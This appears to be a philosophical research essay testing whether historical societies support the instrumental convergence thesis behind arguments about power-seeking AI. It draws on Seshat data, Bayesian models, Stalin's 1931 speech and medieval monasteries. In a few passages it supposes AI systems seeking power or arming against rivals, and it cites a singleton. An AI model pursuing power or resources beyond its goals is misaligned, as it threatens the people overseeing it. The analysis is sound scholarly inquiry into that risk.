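The best quantitative evidence that societies developed alike comes from Seshat, a large historical database. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided the world into ten regions and picked three areas in each, one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. They recorded which polity, or self-governing political unit, controlled each area at hundred-year intervals, starting as early as 9600 BCE and ending no later than 1900. This gave them 414 polities, ranging from villages to empires.

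They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest settlement, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, literature, and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the single score that captures the most variation across all nine. This score captured 77.2 per cent of the variation, compared with the roughly one ninth it would have captured if the characteristics were uncorrelated. A polity with a big capital usually also had officials, roads and written records.

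To check that the pattern held widely, Turchin and colleagues fitted their equations to nine regions and used them to predict the tenth. On their scale, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. The typical result was 0.91 for North America and 0.72 for Africa, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had eight polities to predict. They suggest that small societies may also have borrowed writing or money from larger neighbours without otherwise becoming more complex.

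In a letter to the journal, Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe proposed population density as a further dimension and argued that better data on farming and towns would have strengthened the second component. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues say that density is hard to interpret, since a small, simple society can be crowded where food is plentiful, and that the size of the capital already reflects urbanisation. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, which reanalysed 285 of the polities, notes that the second component explains about 6 per cent of the variation and that Turchin and colleagues did not discuss it. *The two types of society* found much the same main dimension, but with most polities in two large groups and a smaller group bridging them.

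The letter also questioned how the team handled missing data. About 3,700 of 21,000 entries were missing, and the team estimated them from the other variables, which could make the variables look more closely related than they are. To prevent this, the team added random error to each estimate. It also made the regional predictions using only polities with complete records.

Slingerland and colleagues made a broader complaint about coding. They criticised the data behind another Seshat paper, on belief in moralising gods, including how the work was divided between research assistants and experts. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the data in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. Reanalyses that use the same entries cannot settle this dispute. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, counted eight quantitative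 works on the evolution of social complexity, six of them based on Seshat, so the studies, like the societies, are not independent of one another (Galton's problem).

The main result has survived these criticisms fairly well. But Seshat's variables describe how polities were organised, and the study did not measure their members' final goals. It is therefore much stronger evidence that societies developed alike than that they did so despite having different final goals.

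The 414 polities are also not 414 independent cases, because each inherits a good deal from those that ruled the same area before it. Turchin and colleagues spread their sample around the world partly to limit this dependence, known as Galton's problem, and copying cannot explain everything they found. They describe societies in Mississippi and China as having evolved independently, and people invented writing separately in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica. But even if every society in the sample had developed independently, their members would all be human and so would not have different drives.

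### A model of the shared cause

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much that matters. In the model, a society "converges" if it seeks the same technology as the others.

- If the convergence thesis is true, every society converges.
- If the thesis is false, there is still a probability q that shared causes make all of them converge.
- If the thesis is false and the shared causes are not strong enough, each society converges by chance with probability r, independently of the rest.

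When the thesis is false, the probability that all n societies converge is q + (1 − q)rⁿ. When it is true, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio for n converging societies is therefore

1 / (q + (1 − q)rⁿ).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/q, which it can never exceed. With r = 0.5 and a starting belief of 50 per cent, the belief in the thesis becomes:

| q | After one society | After three | After ten | Ceiling |
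|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

At q = 0.8, the first society raises the belief from 50 to 53 per cent, and all the other societies that ever existed could together add only about three more points. The chance r affects how quickly the belief approaches this ceiling, but the ceiling depends only on q and the starting belief. People who disagree about what history shows should therefore focus more on estimating q, using evidence about how similar human drives are and how different human ideologies are, than on finding another example.

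Treating the societies as independent is an easy mistake to make. At q = 0.8, a single converging society has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Raising that to the tenth power for ten societies gives 2.87, which leads to a belief of 74 per cent instead of 56. With a hundred societies, the same mistake leads to more than 99.9 per cent. The ratios can't be multiplied this way because, if the shared causes are strong enough to move every society, the second society would have converged anyway.

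The effective sample size gives a rough check. If the thesis is false and q = 0.8, the correlation between societies in this model is about 0.44, so ten societies count as about two independent cases. Two independent cases would raise the belief to 55 per cent, which is close to the right answer. This approximation is less accurate at q = 0.2, where it gives 89 per cent instead of 83, because the formula measures the precision of an average, while the model's result depends on how unlikely it is that all the societies agree.

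Mayo's standard leads to a similar conclusion. A false thesis would fail this test only if some society did not converge, and the probability of that is at most 1 − q. At q = 0.8, a false thesis would pass at least 80% of the time, however many societies we examine, so the test is not severe.

The model assumes that a true thesis guarantees convergence, which favours the argument from history. If the thesis made unanimous agreement only 90 per cent probable, then at q = 0.8 that agreement would multiply the odds of the thesis by at most 0.9/0.8, raising its probability from 50 per cent to 53.

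### Rivalry as a second shared cause

Rivalry can also raise q, as evolved drives can. It frightens people into arming themselves, and it removes societies that fall behind. If five of ten kingdoms care about better weapons and conquer the other five, a historian who studies the survivors will find that every one of them wanted better weapons. The agreement is real, but the conquests produced it by removing the kingdoms that disagreed.

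The Seshat data offer some support for this. Turchin and colleagues found a long-run shift towards complexity, which fits the hypothesis that competition between groups, especially war, favoured large and complex societies. They also note that some collapses are hidden in their data because a large neighbour took over the area immediately. The record for such an area shows one complex society after another, so a reader could miss that the first had failed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* likewise reports that increases in complexity appear more common than decreases, which suggests a force pushing in one direction, though neither finding proves that the force was war.

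*Rise of the war machines* is more relevant because it used Seshat to study military technology over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology, while a state's own population, territory and government played no major role. A state's weapons therefore seem to have depended more on what was available around it than on its own size or sophistication, as one would expect if states copied their neighbours or had to keep up with them. However, those state-level factors do not measure ideology, so the result does not show that creeds made no difference.

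Suppose that evolved drives alone would make every society converge with probability 0.6, and that a second, independent cause, rivalry, would do so alone with probability 0.5. The probability that neither does so is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so q rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the ceiling on the belief falls from 63 to 56 per cent. The two causes are probably not independent, however, because fearful people make rivalries worse.

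Unlike fear of death, rivalry could also affect agents that did not evolve, so competing AI systems might arm themselves for the same reasons that kingdoms did. This reasoning would not apply to Bostrom's singleton, which would have no serious rivals.

### Societies that do not converge

Agreement is weak evidence, but a single society that refused a technology everyone else wanted would refute the strict version of the thesis used in the model so far. Bostrom's own version is looser, but he does not specify how many exceptions it allows, and the result depends on that number.

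Suppose the thesis allows for exceptions in 5 per cent of societies. If the thesis is false and q = 0.8, a given society fails to converge only when the shared causes are too weak and chance also goes against convergence, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, so one society that fails to converge lowers a belief of 50 per cent to 33 per cent. If the thesis allows for 10 per cent exceptions, the ratio is 1 and the belief does not change. A society that fails to converge is stronger evidence against the thesis when shared causes are weaker. At q = 0.2 and with 5 per cent exceptions, it would lower the belief from 50 to 11 per cent.

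So at q = 0.8, a single refusal can lower the belief by 17 points, while any number of converging societies can raise it by only six. History could therefore weaken the thesis more than strengthen it, provided that defenders of the thesis say in advance how many exceptions they expect. They could not protect the thesis by expecting many. With 20 per cent exceptions, the ratio would be 2 and a refusal would count in favour of the thesis, which is absurd. Evolved drives and rivalry would act on people even if the thesis were true, so the rate of exceptions the thesis allows among humans ought to be low.

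These figures are for one society considered by itself, and the model breaks down when applied to nine converging societies plus the one that refused. It treats shared causes as all or nothing, so one refusal proves that they were too weak, and the model then treats the nine agreements as coincidence, like nine coins all landing heads. If the thesis allows 5 per cent exceptions, the ratio is about 160 in its favour. It is more realistic to assume that strong shared causes give each society a 95 per cent chance of converging instead of a certainty, since fear can move most societies without moving all of them. The same record of nine and one then has a ratio of about 1.24, and the belief ends up at 55 per cent.

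A society's lack of a technology counts as a refusal only if its people knew about the technology, could have had it, and turned it down. Turchin and colleagues found large regional differences in when and how fast complexity grew, but a society that had no writing in some century may not have heard of it. Refusals are also hard to find because societies that refused weapons may have been conquered by rival neighbours before anyone wrote much about them.

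### People who want little power

Individuals provide far more exceptions than societies do, at least when the means is power, because most people do not try to get much of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has joked that we already know of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer: "They're called women". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes this in answering the objection that humans are not especially power-seeking.

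Carlsmith agrees that whether someone seeks power depends on their goals, abilities and circumstances, as well as on intelligence and planning. Most people are about as capable as those around them, face laws and social pressure, and have moral objections to many ways of getting ahead. For nearly all of them, trying to found a billion-dollar company would be a poor use of their lives, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Carlsmith concludes that people do seek power when it is easy to get, and that their usual restraint is compatible with instrumental convergence.

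This is a good answer to the objection, because it explains why modest people would not refute the thesis. But if a founder fits the thesis because she seeks power, and her contented neighbour fits it because seeking power wasn't worth it for him, then neither case really tests it. Karl Popper made this complaint about Alfred Adler's psychology, as *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) recounts. Adler's followers could explain anything a patient did by an inferiority complex, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

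Likelihood ratios make the complaint more exact. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities that a given person is ambitious and that they are restrained must add up to one. If ambition is 60 per cent probable under the thesis and 50 per cent probable under its denial, an ambitious person has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which supports the thesis, and a restrained person has a ratio of 0.8, which counts against it. If restraint has a ratio of exactly 1, so does ambition. Carlsmith claims only that restraint is compatible with convergence, which avoids counting both ambition and restraint as support. But anyone who accepts his answer and thinks that restrained people are no evidence against the thesis has to stop counting ambitious people as evidence for it.

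Carlsmith describes convergence as an empirical claim. If an agent is planning towards a goal, power would serve that goal, and the agent is in a position to see this, then we should expect it to seek power by default. A researcher could test this by finding people who knew power would help them and could have gained it safely and with little sacrifice, then counting how many took it. She would have to judge how much sacrifice was involved before looking at what people chose, because the test fails if she concludes that the sacrifice must have been large whenever somebody declined.

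Scruples make it difficult to decide what counts as a drawback of taking power. A defender of the thesis might include the conscience that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. But his conscience reflects some of his final goals. If the drawbacks include everything a person cares about, the prediction is only that people take power when, all things considered, they prefer to have it, which nobody would deny. The test is informative only if it limits the drawbacks to things such as time, danger and punishment, and then Thorstad's restraint counts against the claim that agents pursue whatever is useful to them.

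Even a clean result in which everyone crossed the street for the cheque would barely change the belief. Money buys food and safety and often brings admiration, so almost every human being has an evolved reason to cross, and q would be close to one. Carlsmith does not need the cheque as evidence, because he argues for convergence on the grounds that power is useful for pursuing objectives. He says explicitly that he is not inferring what AI systems will do from the fact that humans seek power.

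## Weighing the reply that human ideologies differ enough

History is good evidence for convergence only if q is fairly low, where q is the probability that shared causes would have produced the agreement even if the thesis were false. Defenders of the thesis can reply that critics set q too high because they underrate how much ideologies differ. A medieval bishop, a Mongol khan and a Soviet planner wanted very different worlds, so it seems unreasonable to count them as one agent three times. Five arguments of widely varying strength support this reply, but the best of them does not affect q.

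### People who die for a creed

In 203, a Roman governor in Carthage ordered Vibia Perpetua, a young Christian mother, to offer a sacrifice for the emperors. Her father begged her to do it for her baby's sake. She refused and died in the arena. If her creed outweighed both her fear of death and her love for her child, it seems to have changed what she wanted as an end in itself. If so, human final goals differ much more than the critics admit.

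A martyr's death doesn't clearly show her final goals, though. Perpetua expected eternal life and believed she would lose it by offering the sacrifice, so someone with an ordinary desire to live might have done what she did. She and the governor could have differed mostly in their beliefs. An atheist revolutionary who faces a firing squad rather than betray his comrades is a better example, since he expects no afterlife. But he may care about loyalty and about what his comrades will think of him, and those motives probably evolved too.

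The argument from history also needs people who lack the usual drives and still want the usual technology. The Christian martyr Perpetua sought no technology. The Japanese pilots who crashed into American ships in 1944 and 1945 come closer, because they were going to die and still needed planes and bombs. Fear for their own lives does not explain that, but fear for their families and country might, as might rivalry. The engineers who built the planes also presumably hoped to survive the war.

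So martyrs lower q a little, because they show that people can override even the strongest drive. But q depends on how several drives and rivalry together affect whole societies, and martyrs are always a small minority. Religious orders, whose members give up wealth, family and rank for decades, are harder for the critics to explain.

### Evidence from varied sources

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does, other things being equal. For example, a nurse who doubts a thermometer reading learns more from a second thermometer than from using the first one again. Likewise, a communist, a Confucian and a Christian society that all want guns should support convergence more than three Christian societies that do.

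Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that the principle has exceptions. In their model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, which is more probable if the hypothesis is true, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or worthless. A worthless instrument gives a positive reading with probability a, whatever the facts are. Two positive readings of the same consequence then confirm the hypothesis more if they come from two independent instruments than if they come from one, but only when

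2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1.

Varied evidence therefore gives a hypothesis less support when the instruments are probably worthless and a worthless one seldom gives a positive reading. In one of their examples, r and a are both 0.2, so the left side is 1.28. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and the consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive readings from a single instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 80 per cent, while one from each of two instruments raises it to only 77 per cent. A worthless instrument would give two positive readings only 4 per cent of the time, so getting two is evidence that the instrument works. The probability that it is reliable rises from 20 to 76 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for each of the two separate instruments.

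A second positive reading can even lower confidence in the hypothesis if the same instrument tests two different consequences of it. Suppose that r is still 0.2, but a worthless instrument gives a positive reading 80 per cent of the time, and each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 51.5 per cent, and the second lowers it to 50.8 per cent, because an instrument that gives a positive reading for everything is probably broken. Readers might similarly doubt a historian who finds a desire for technology in every society she studies.

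Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, object to the way this model treats unreliable instruments. In the model, an unreliable instrument gives random readings, but a faulty instrument often errs in the same direction every time. They instead treat an unreliable source as biased, so its second report always matches its first. Independent sources then always give stronger support than a single source. With the numbers from the first example, a second positive report from the same source leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 65 per cent, while one from an independent source still raises it to 77 per cent.

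Evolved drives are much more like a bias than a coin toss, since a fear that made one society want weapons would probably make the next one want them too. This version of the model therefore fits history better. It favours variety, but that would help the reply only if the societies differed in whatever might make them misleading as sources. Here that is human nature, which communists and Christians share.

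Frightened people can also think about what would serve their creed, so their choices may tell us something about convergence. This makes real societies more informative than an unreliable source in either model in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), which gives totally irrelevant information. But the influence of fear on a choice is hard to separate from the influence of reasoning about the creed.

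Claveau and Grenier found that checking different consequences does not always help either. In Claveau's earlier paper, *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), variety failed to help only when the sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. When the model includes separate consequences, variety can fail to help even when the sources are probably reliable. They therefore regard the principle as at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For example, if an event would almost never happen unless the hypothesis were true, two doubtful reports of that event can be stronger evidence than one doubtful report of each of two such events, because what matters most is being sure that it happened. Similarly, a single society that certainly lacked human fears and certainly built missiles would be stronger evidence than a long list of doubtful cases.

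Bovens and Hartmann also mention the philosopher Paul Horwich's account, in which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out more rival hypotheses. This seems the most useful way to judge the argument. The variety of creeds rules out explanations that depend on a single creed, but it doesn't rule out evolved drives as the explanation, so it gives no reason to lower q.

### What metal, writing and engines are good for

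The best of the five arguments does not depend on motives. Even if hunger, fear and vanity had driven every smith who ever lived, iron would still hold an edge and so be useful for ploughs, swords and surgeons' knives. Those drives can explain why people wanted iron tools, but the tools cut because of iron's physical properties. Shared human drives therefore weaken history much more as evidence about what agents pursue than as evidence about which means work.

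People have also kept finding uses for tools that the inventors never had in mind. Writing in Mesopotamia seems to have begun with accounts of goods such as grain and livestock, and scribes later used it for hymns, laws and records of the stars. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, and later ones drove cotton mills and pulled trains. In 1908, a railway that the Ottoman sultan had promoted as a way to carry pilgrims towards Mecca reached Medina, and it carried soldiers as well. The English engineers who improved the mine pump had neither use in mind. If a tool serves a purpose that its makers did not share, its usefulness evidently does not depend on their purpose.

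We can learn more from this than from imagining how a sand-counter would use cheap energy, because imagination tends to leave out the conditions a tool needs. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay animals but, as far as archaeologists know, did not build carts, probably because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. The wheel is useful for many ends, but much less so without something to pull the load. Historians also need to check that a technology served the people who adopted it, which is doubtful for some of the earliest farmers. People remember inventions that had many uses better than those that had none, so the record supports the claim that some means are useful for very many ends, but not that most inventions are.

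All these ends were human, but the argument extends to other goals without relying on human psychology. Praying in a temple, besieging a city and taxing a province have little in common as aims, but they all require people to move matter, store information or use energy. So does any goal that involves changing the physical world on a large scale. Metal, writing and engines help with those tasks because of their physical properties, which would be the same for a machine whose goal was to compute digits of pi. History therefore supports the usefulness claim even if q is close to one.

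An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank, although the money would help him. Human drives often make people want what is useful to them. A farmer with an iron plough soon wants a second field, because he gets hungry every day and his neighbour already has two. Historians have no record of anyone without such drives, so they cannot tell how often reasoning alone would have led people to pursue useful things.

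### Stalin's speech on industrial backwardness

Written records sometimes preserve leaders' reasoning as well as their choices. If a leader derived the need for technology from his ideology, step by step, that would seem to be an instance of the convergence thesis. One of the clearest examples is Joseph Stalin's speech in Moscow on 4 February 1931 to a conference of factory directors, engineers and foremen. The delegates were about to promise a 45 per cent increase in industrial output for 1931. They had promised 31 to 32 per cent for 1930 and achieved 25 per cent.

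In *The Tasks of Business Executives* (1931), Stalin reasons from an end back to the means. When people asked whether industrialization could go more slowly, he answered that the socialist fatherland must keep its independence, and that "those who fall behind get beaten". He said that foreign powers, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons, had beaten the old Russia because it was backward. He put the Soviet Union fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and gave it ten years to catch up, so its managers had to learn how their own factories worked.

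Stalin's second goal was to meet the Soviet Union's obligations to the working class of the whole world, which had supported it because it was the first country to build socialism. "We place them higher", he said of these obligations. He argued that if Soviet industry grew fast enough, workers abroad would see that socialism succeeded and would promote the world revolution. In his view both goals required the same pace of industrial growth, so this is a small-scale example of different goals converging on the same means.

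The speech clearly shows that Stalin wanted blast furnaces as a means to something else. It is harder to tell which end mattered to him. It may well have been communism, since he ranked the world's workers above his own country. He also said that Russian workers had no fatherland until they took power, which would mean the state was worth defending only because it was socialist.

But the speech gets its urgency from the part about survival. A historian's introduction to an abridged copy likewise says that Stalin made industrialisation urgent by pointing to national power and defence. Every defeat he listed happened before the revolution, and a tsarist minister could have read out the same list and asked for the same factories. Stalin called beating the weak "the jungle law of capitalism", but the Mongol khans on his list were not capitalists. The threat of defeat also moves most audiences,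 and a public speech is better evidence of what Stalin thought would persuade people than of his own motives.

To tell which end Stalin put first, we would need a decision in which the two conflicted, and in this speech he said that they coincided. His later decision to sign a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany, in August 1939, looks like a better test, because the Nazi government had jailed and killed German communists. The pact suggests that he put the state first. But he could have defended it as a way to save the one country on which the revolution depended, which would make the state's survival a means to communism.

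So the speech is a good example of someone deriving both self-preservation and technology from an unusual creed if communism was his final goal, but an example of fear and rivalry if his final goal was the survival of the state. He would probably have said much the same in either case, so the speech hardly changes q. It does make it less likely that Soviet leaders wanted technology only out of habit or imitation, but critics who blame evolved drives don't claim this, since a frightened person can reason from ends to means as well as anyone.

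Stalin's complaints about his managers count slightly against the pursuit claim. About ten years earlier, the party had told its members to leave production to the old experts for the time being and study it themselves. According to Stalin, many left production to the experts but never studied it, because signing papers is easier than managing production. He had an obvious motive to blame them for missed targets. Still, if he was even partly right, a good number of them didn't bother to master technology, even though their ideology, their government and a national emergency all gave them reasons to.

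### Motives that people may learn

The critics treat fear of death and desire for power as shared causes because they think evolution supplied both. If people instead learn these motives in childhood, by discovering that life and power help with everything else they want, the motives are examples of convergence. Agreement between societies would then be better evidence for the thesis, and q would be lower.

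Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI and the brain, argued about this at length in comments, some of them under Byrnes's post *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Cannell's position relies on a quantity called empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel, which is roughly how much the agent's choice of actions can affect what it later senses. An agent that has four possible actions with four distinguishable results has 2 bits of empowerment. It has none if all four actions lead to the same result, and a dead agent also has none.

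Cannell thinks that a general drive for empowerment, together with curiosity, explains most of what people do. In his post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he suspects that nearly everyone would like more wealth, health, power and options, whatever their values.

Byrnes and Cannell came closest to agreement on death. Byrnes had suggested that evolution might give people a drive to stay alive as an end in itself. Cannell answered that babies have no concept of death, and that people learn to avoid death because it would leave them with no power over anything. Byrnes conceded the point and offered bodily injury as a better example, since pain is innate. He added that someone may also avoid injury as a means to something else, such as playing in Sunday's game. This fits the evidence that survival is a universal concern, because natural selection can keep an animal alive by making it dislike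 pain, hunger and heights, without giving it any idea of death.

They did not agree about status. Cannell's explanation begins with an infant who is learning to control its own limbs. The child soon finds that what its parents believe and want also affects what happens to it, so it tries to influence them in much the same way, and a desire for status grows out of that. Byrnes thinks that the desire is at least partly innate, and that it got into the genome because status tends to bring power. He proposed several ways to tell an innate motive from a learned one:

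- Very young animals may show the behavior before they could have learned it. Baby mice that have never seen a bird run from one the first time.
- The benefit may come too late for the animal to learn from it, as when play-fighting makes a young animal a better fighter years afterwards.
- Differences in how much people care may be heritable, in a way that general intelligence does not explain.
- People may keep doing the thing when it brings no power. They feel envy or anger towards fictional characters, for example.
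- The motive may come with a specific involuntary reaction, such as a facial expression that people everywhere share.

Byrnes thought that the first four of these supported an innate desire for status, and gave most weight to heritability. If people wanted status only because it was useful, he argued, it would be odd for genes to make some people want it much more than others. Cannell replied that genes might affect the desire indirectly, for instance by making one child more curious about the world and another keener to control it. That is possible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a general drive with adjustable settings could fit almost any pattern of inheritance. Byrnes's case is not conclusive either, since he relied partly on what he believed the genetic evidence to be. He seems to have the stronger argument about the desire for revenge, though. People sometimes pursue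 revenge even when it means giving up everything else they want, which would be strange if they wanted it only as a means to other things. Cannell accepted that the anger behind it is innate.

Even if Cannell is right about both death and status, the argument from history gains less than one would expect, because his theory treats the drive for empowerment as innate. People would then agree about weapons and engines because they were all born wanting control, which explains the agreement more directly than fear does. Natural selection may have favored the drive because control helps with so many things, and that would further support the usefulness claim. But it would not show that an agent born without the drive would reason its way to the same behavior. If Cannell is right that any powerful learning system needs such a drive, humans would resemble those systems because they share it, and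 the variety of human creeds would be irrelevant.

The argument from history would be strongest if people had no inborn interest in control and worked out its value from their other wants, though neither of them quite defends this version. Even then, those other wants would include food, comfort and relief from pain, which everyone wants, so history would show that a small set of similar wants leads people to seek power. That convergence is real and justifies a somewhat lower q, but it covers only a few of the goals that an agent might have.

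### How far the five arguments lower q

The table starts from q = 0.8, as in several earlier examples. The reductions are rough judgements, and another reader could reasonably double or ignore one of them. Together they total 0.05 to 0.15, which would lower q to between 0.75 and 0.65. Agreement between societies could then raise a 50 per cent belief in the convergence thesis to at most 57 to 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when q is 0.8.

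| Argument | Effect on q | Reasonable reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Creeds can override survival | Small, since martyrs are few and keep other human motives | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Varied creeds are varied evidence | None, since evolved drives predict the same agreement | 0 |
| Metal, writing and engines serve many ends | None, but it supports the usefulness claim | 0 |
| Leaders reason from ends to means | Very small, since frightened people do so too | 0 to 0.02 |
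| People learn some motives as means | The largest, if they learn them without an inborn drive for control | 0.03 to 0.08 |

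## Checking religious orders that renounced wealth, family and rank

Monks and nuns give up property, sex and rank for decades, and somebody still has to run the household, so they have more occasions to want a better tool than martyrs, who die quickly and seldom need much equipment. If people who had renounced wealth still built mills and lent money, ambition would explain it less easily than it explains the arsenals of the superpowers. The probability that shared causes would have produced the agreement anyway, q, would then be lower for religious orders than for ordinary states.

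Historians know at least three such groups well enough to check this: the Cistercian monks of medieval Europe, the Buddhist monasteries of medieval China and the American Shakers. For each group, one can ask what its rule forbade, what it acquired or invented, what reasons its members gave, and which of the usual drives they still had.

### The Cistercians

A group of French monks founded the Cistercian order in 1098 because they thought the Benedictines had drifted from the Rule of St Benedict, a short sixth-century guide to monastic life. *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015) summarises the order's early statutes, which required monks to live by their own manual labour. They could not own parish churches, take tithes from other people's work, or keep dependent peasants, ovens or mills. They also gave up painting pictures and decorating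 books, which they considered useless labour.

The monks soon owned a great deal. They gathered land into compact farms called granges, bred horses and cattle, sold wool and used advanced irrigation. Andersen and colleagues repeat a claim by Jean Gimpel, a historian of medieval technology, that every monastery had a model factory, often as large as its church, that used water power to crush wheat, sieve flour, full cloth and tan leather, though "every" is probably too strong for an order with hundreds of houses. Gimpel also describes the monks as skilled metalworkers. Slag from Laskill, an outstation of Rievaulx Abbey in Yorkshire, contains unusually little iron, which suggests that the furnace there was efficient.

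The mills may not have broken the rule as plainly as they seem to. The statutes list mills among sources of income attached to land, so the founders may have objected to living off other people's grain rather than to waterwheels.

Several historians have suggested that the monks wanted machines to spend less time working and more time praying. If so, a goal that has little to do with comfort led them to the same engineering that other millers wanted for money, as the convergence thesis predicts. An anonymous medieval description of Clairvaux, a large Cistercian abbey in Champagne, fits this explanation. Its writer is grateful to the river for grinding the grain and fulling the cloth, work that would otherwise have worn out men and horses. But the founders had brought back manual labour because they thought it was good for monks, which gave the monks less reason to want machines.

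The order's machinery is stronger evidence than its savings, because someone had to decide to build a waterwheel. People who work hard and consume little get richer whether or not they want to, and Andersen and colleagues note that the monks' asceticism raised investment in this way.

The monks still needed food and clothing, and they relied on people who had given up less. Lay brothers, who were illiterate peasants living under a milder version of the rule, did much of the farm work alongside hired labourers. Landowners gave the order land in the hope of saving their own souls. But many monks do seem to have meant their vows. When Henry VIII's government began to close the English monasteries in 1536 and asked monks whether they wanted to leave religious life, remarkably few Cistercians said yes.

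### The order's effect on English counties

Andersen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the Cistercians had made the areas around them richer. The sociologist Max Weber had argued in 1905 that Protestant respect for hard work and thrift helped capitalism develop. Andersen and colleagues suspected that the Cistercians had spread the same values centuries before Luther.

In their model, a few people come to value leisure less than their neighbours do. They work harder, earn more and therefore raise more children, who inherit the attitude. If they work 20 per cent harder than everyone else, their share of the population after t generations is

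1 / (1 + z(1/1.2)ᵗ),

where z is the number of other people per member of the group at the start. A group that begins as 1 per cent of the population (z = 99) makes up about half of it after 25 generations, or roughly 500 years. A group that begins as a tenth of 1 per cent is still less than a tenth of the population by then. So a small difference in how many people the monks influenced could eventually make a large difference to a county.

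They tested this on 40 English counties, using a database of 776 religious houses, about a tenth of which were Cistercian. Since county incomes for the period are unknown, they used population growth from 1377 to 1801 instead, assuming that a more productive county could feed more people. They controlled for each county's population in 1377, its soil and its total number of religious houses, and in some versions for coal, Roman roads and other factors. Their estimates imply that raising the Cistercian share of a county's religious houses by ten percentage points went with a population about 16 to 22 per cent larger in 1801. The share of Benedictine houses made no significant difference.

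Andersen and colleagues think it unlikely that the monks simply chose promising places, because the order preferred remote land, and a third of its English houses stood in or near royal forests, where hunting laws made land less valuable to other owners. To check, they used whether a county had a royal forest in the thirteenth century as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects where monasteries stood but should not affect growth in any other way. They estimated that having at least one Cistercian house added about 0.5 log points to a county's growth between 1377 and 1801, which would make its final population about 65 per cent larger. That is roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year, compared with average county growth of 0.16 per cent a year. But only eight counties had no Cistercian house, so the estimate depends a good deal on places like Rutland and Cornwall.

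The timing of the effect matters more to the argument from history than its size. In 1377, counties with Cistercian houses had on average 32 people per square kilometre and the others had 29. In 1600, some sixty years after the last monastery closed, the figures were 32 and 31. A wide gap appeared only by 1801, when they were 64 and 53. Andersen and colleagues think this fits a slow spread of values better than a spread of technology, because better machines should have made a difference while the monks were still there to run them. They cannot rule technology out. If they are right about values, the growth came from farmers who admired hard work and were free to marry, own land and get rich, so it tells us very little about people who have renounced wealth.

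Their evidence on present-day values is mixed. Among 32,358 Europeans, those from regions that once had more Cistercian houses for their size were more likely to want children to learn hard work, but the link with thrift was mostly not significant. The Economic History Society's summary of the research, *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic*, also mentions a rival explanation of Protestant prosperity. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant parts of Prussia did better because Luther wanted people to read the Bible, which improved schooling. In that case too, people became richer as a by-product of a religious aim, without choosing wealth as a means to it.

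### Buddhist monasteries in medieval China

The monastic codes that Buddhists brought to China from India were stricter about money than the Cistercian statutes. Gernet (1995) reports in *Buddhism in Chinese Society*, an economic history of the fifth to tenth centuries, that the codes barred monks from handling gold, silver or money and from trading for profit. Under one code, a monk who had to handle precious things himself was supposed to wear a triple blindfold and wrap his hands in cloth.

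Chinese monasteries nonetheless owned mills, oil presses, pawnshops and estates. Some of the best records come from Dunhuang, an oasis town on the Silk Road. The Jingtu monastery there received more than 60 shih (a shih is about 60 litres) of flour a year in rent from its mills. Half of that would have fed its fifty to seventy residents, and the monastery used flour as currency and sold it to outsiders. At the Anguo nunnery, mill rents supplied 294 of the 309 shih of wheat, millet and hemp that it received from 884 to 886. Monasteries also lent cash against pledges, mostly to officials and other well-off people, and *Entrepreneurship in Asia* describes loans of seed to poor farmers. Monasteries continued to own productive land, and by the thirteenth century, according to *Sacred Economies*, the Tiantong monastery had at least 36 estates, ran water mills and grew tea.

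One of the codes includes a story in which monks reason from an end to a means. Some donors worried that their monastery would fall into ruin after they died, so they gave the monks a fund for repairs. The monks locked it in the treasury, and the building kept crumbling. When the donors asked why nobody had lent the money out at interest, the monks consulted the Buddha. He allowed them to lend it for the benefit of the community if they drew up contracts and took pledges worth twice the loan. *The Business Model of a Buddhist Monasticism* (2020) treats such stories as monks' explanations to themselves, so this one is better evidence of how later monks justified lending than of anything the Buddha said.

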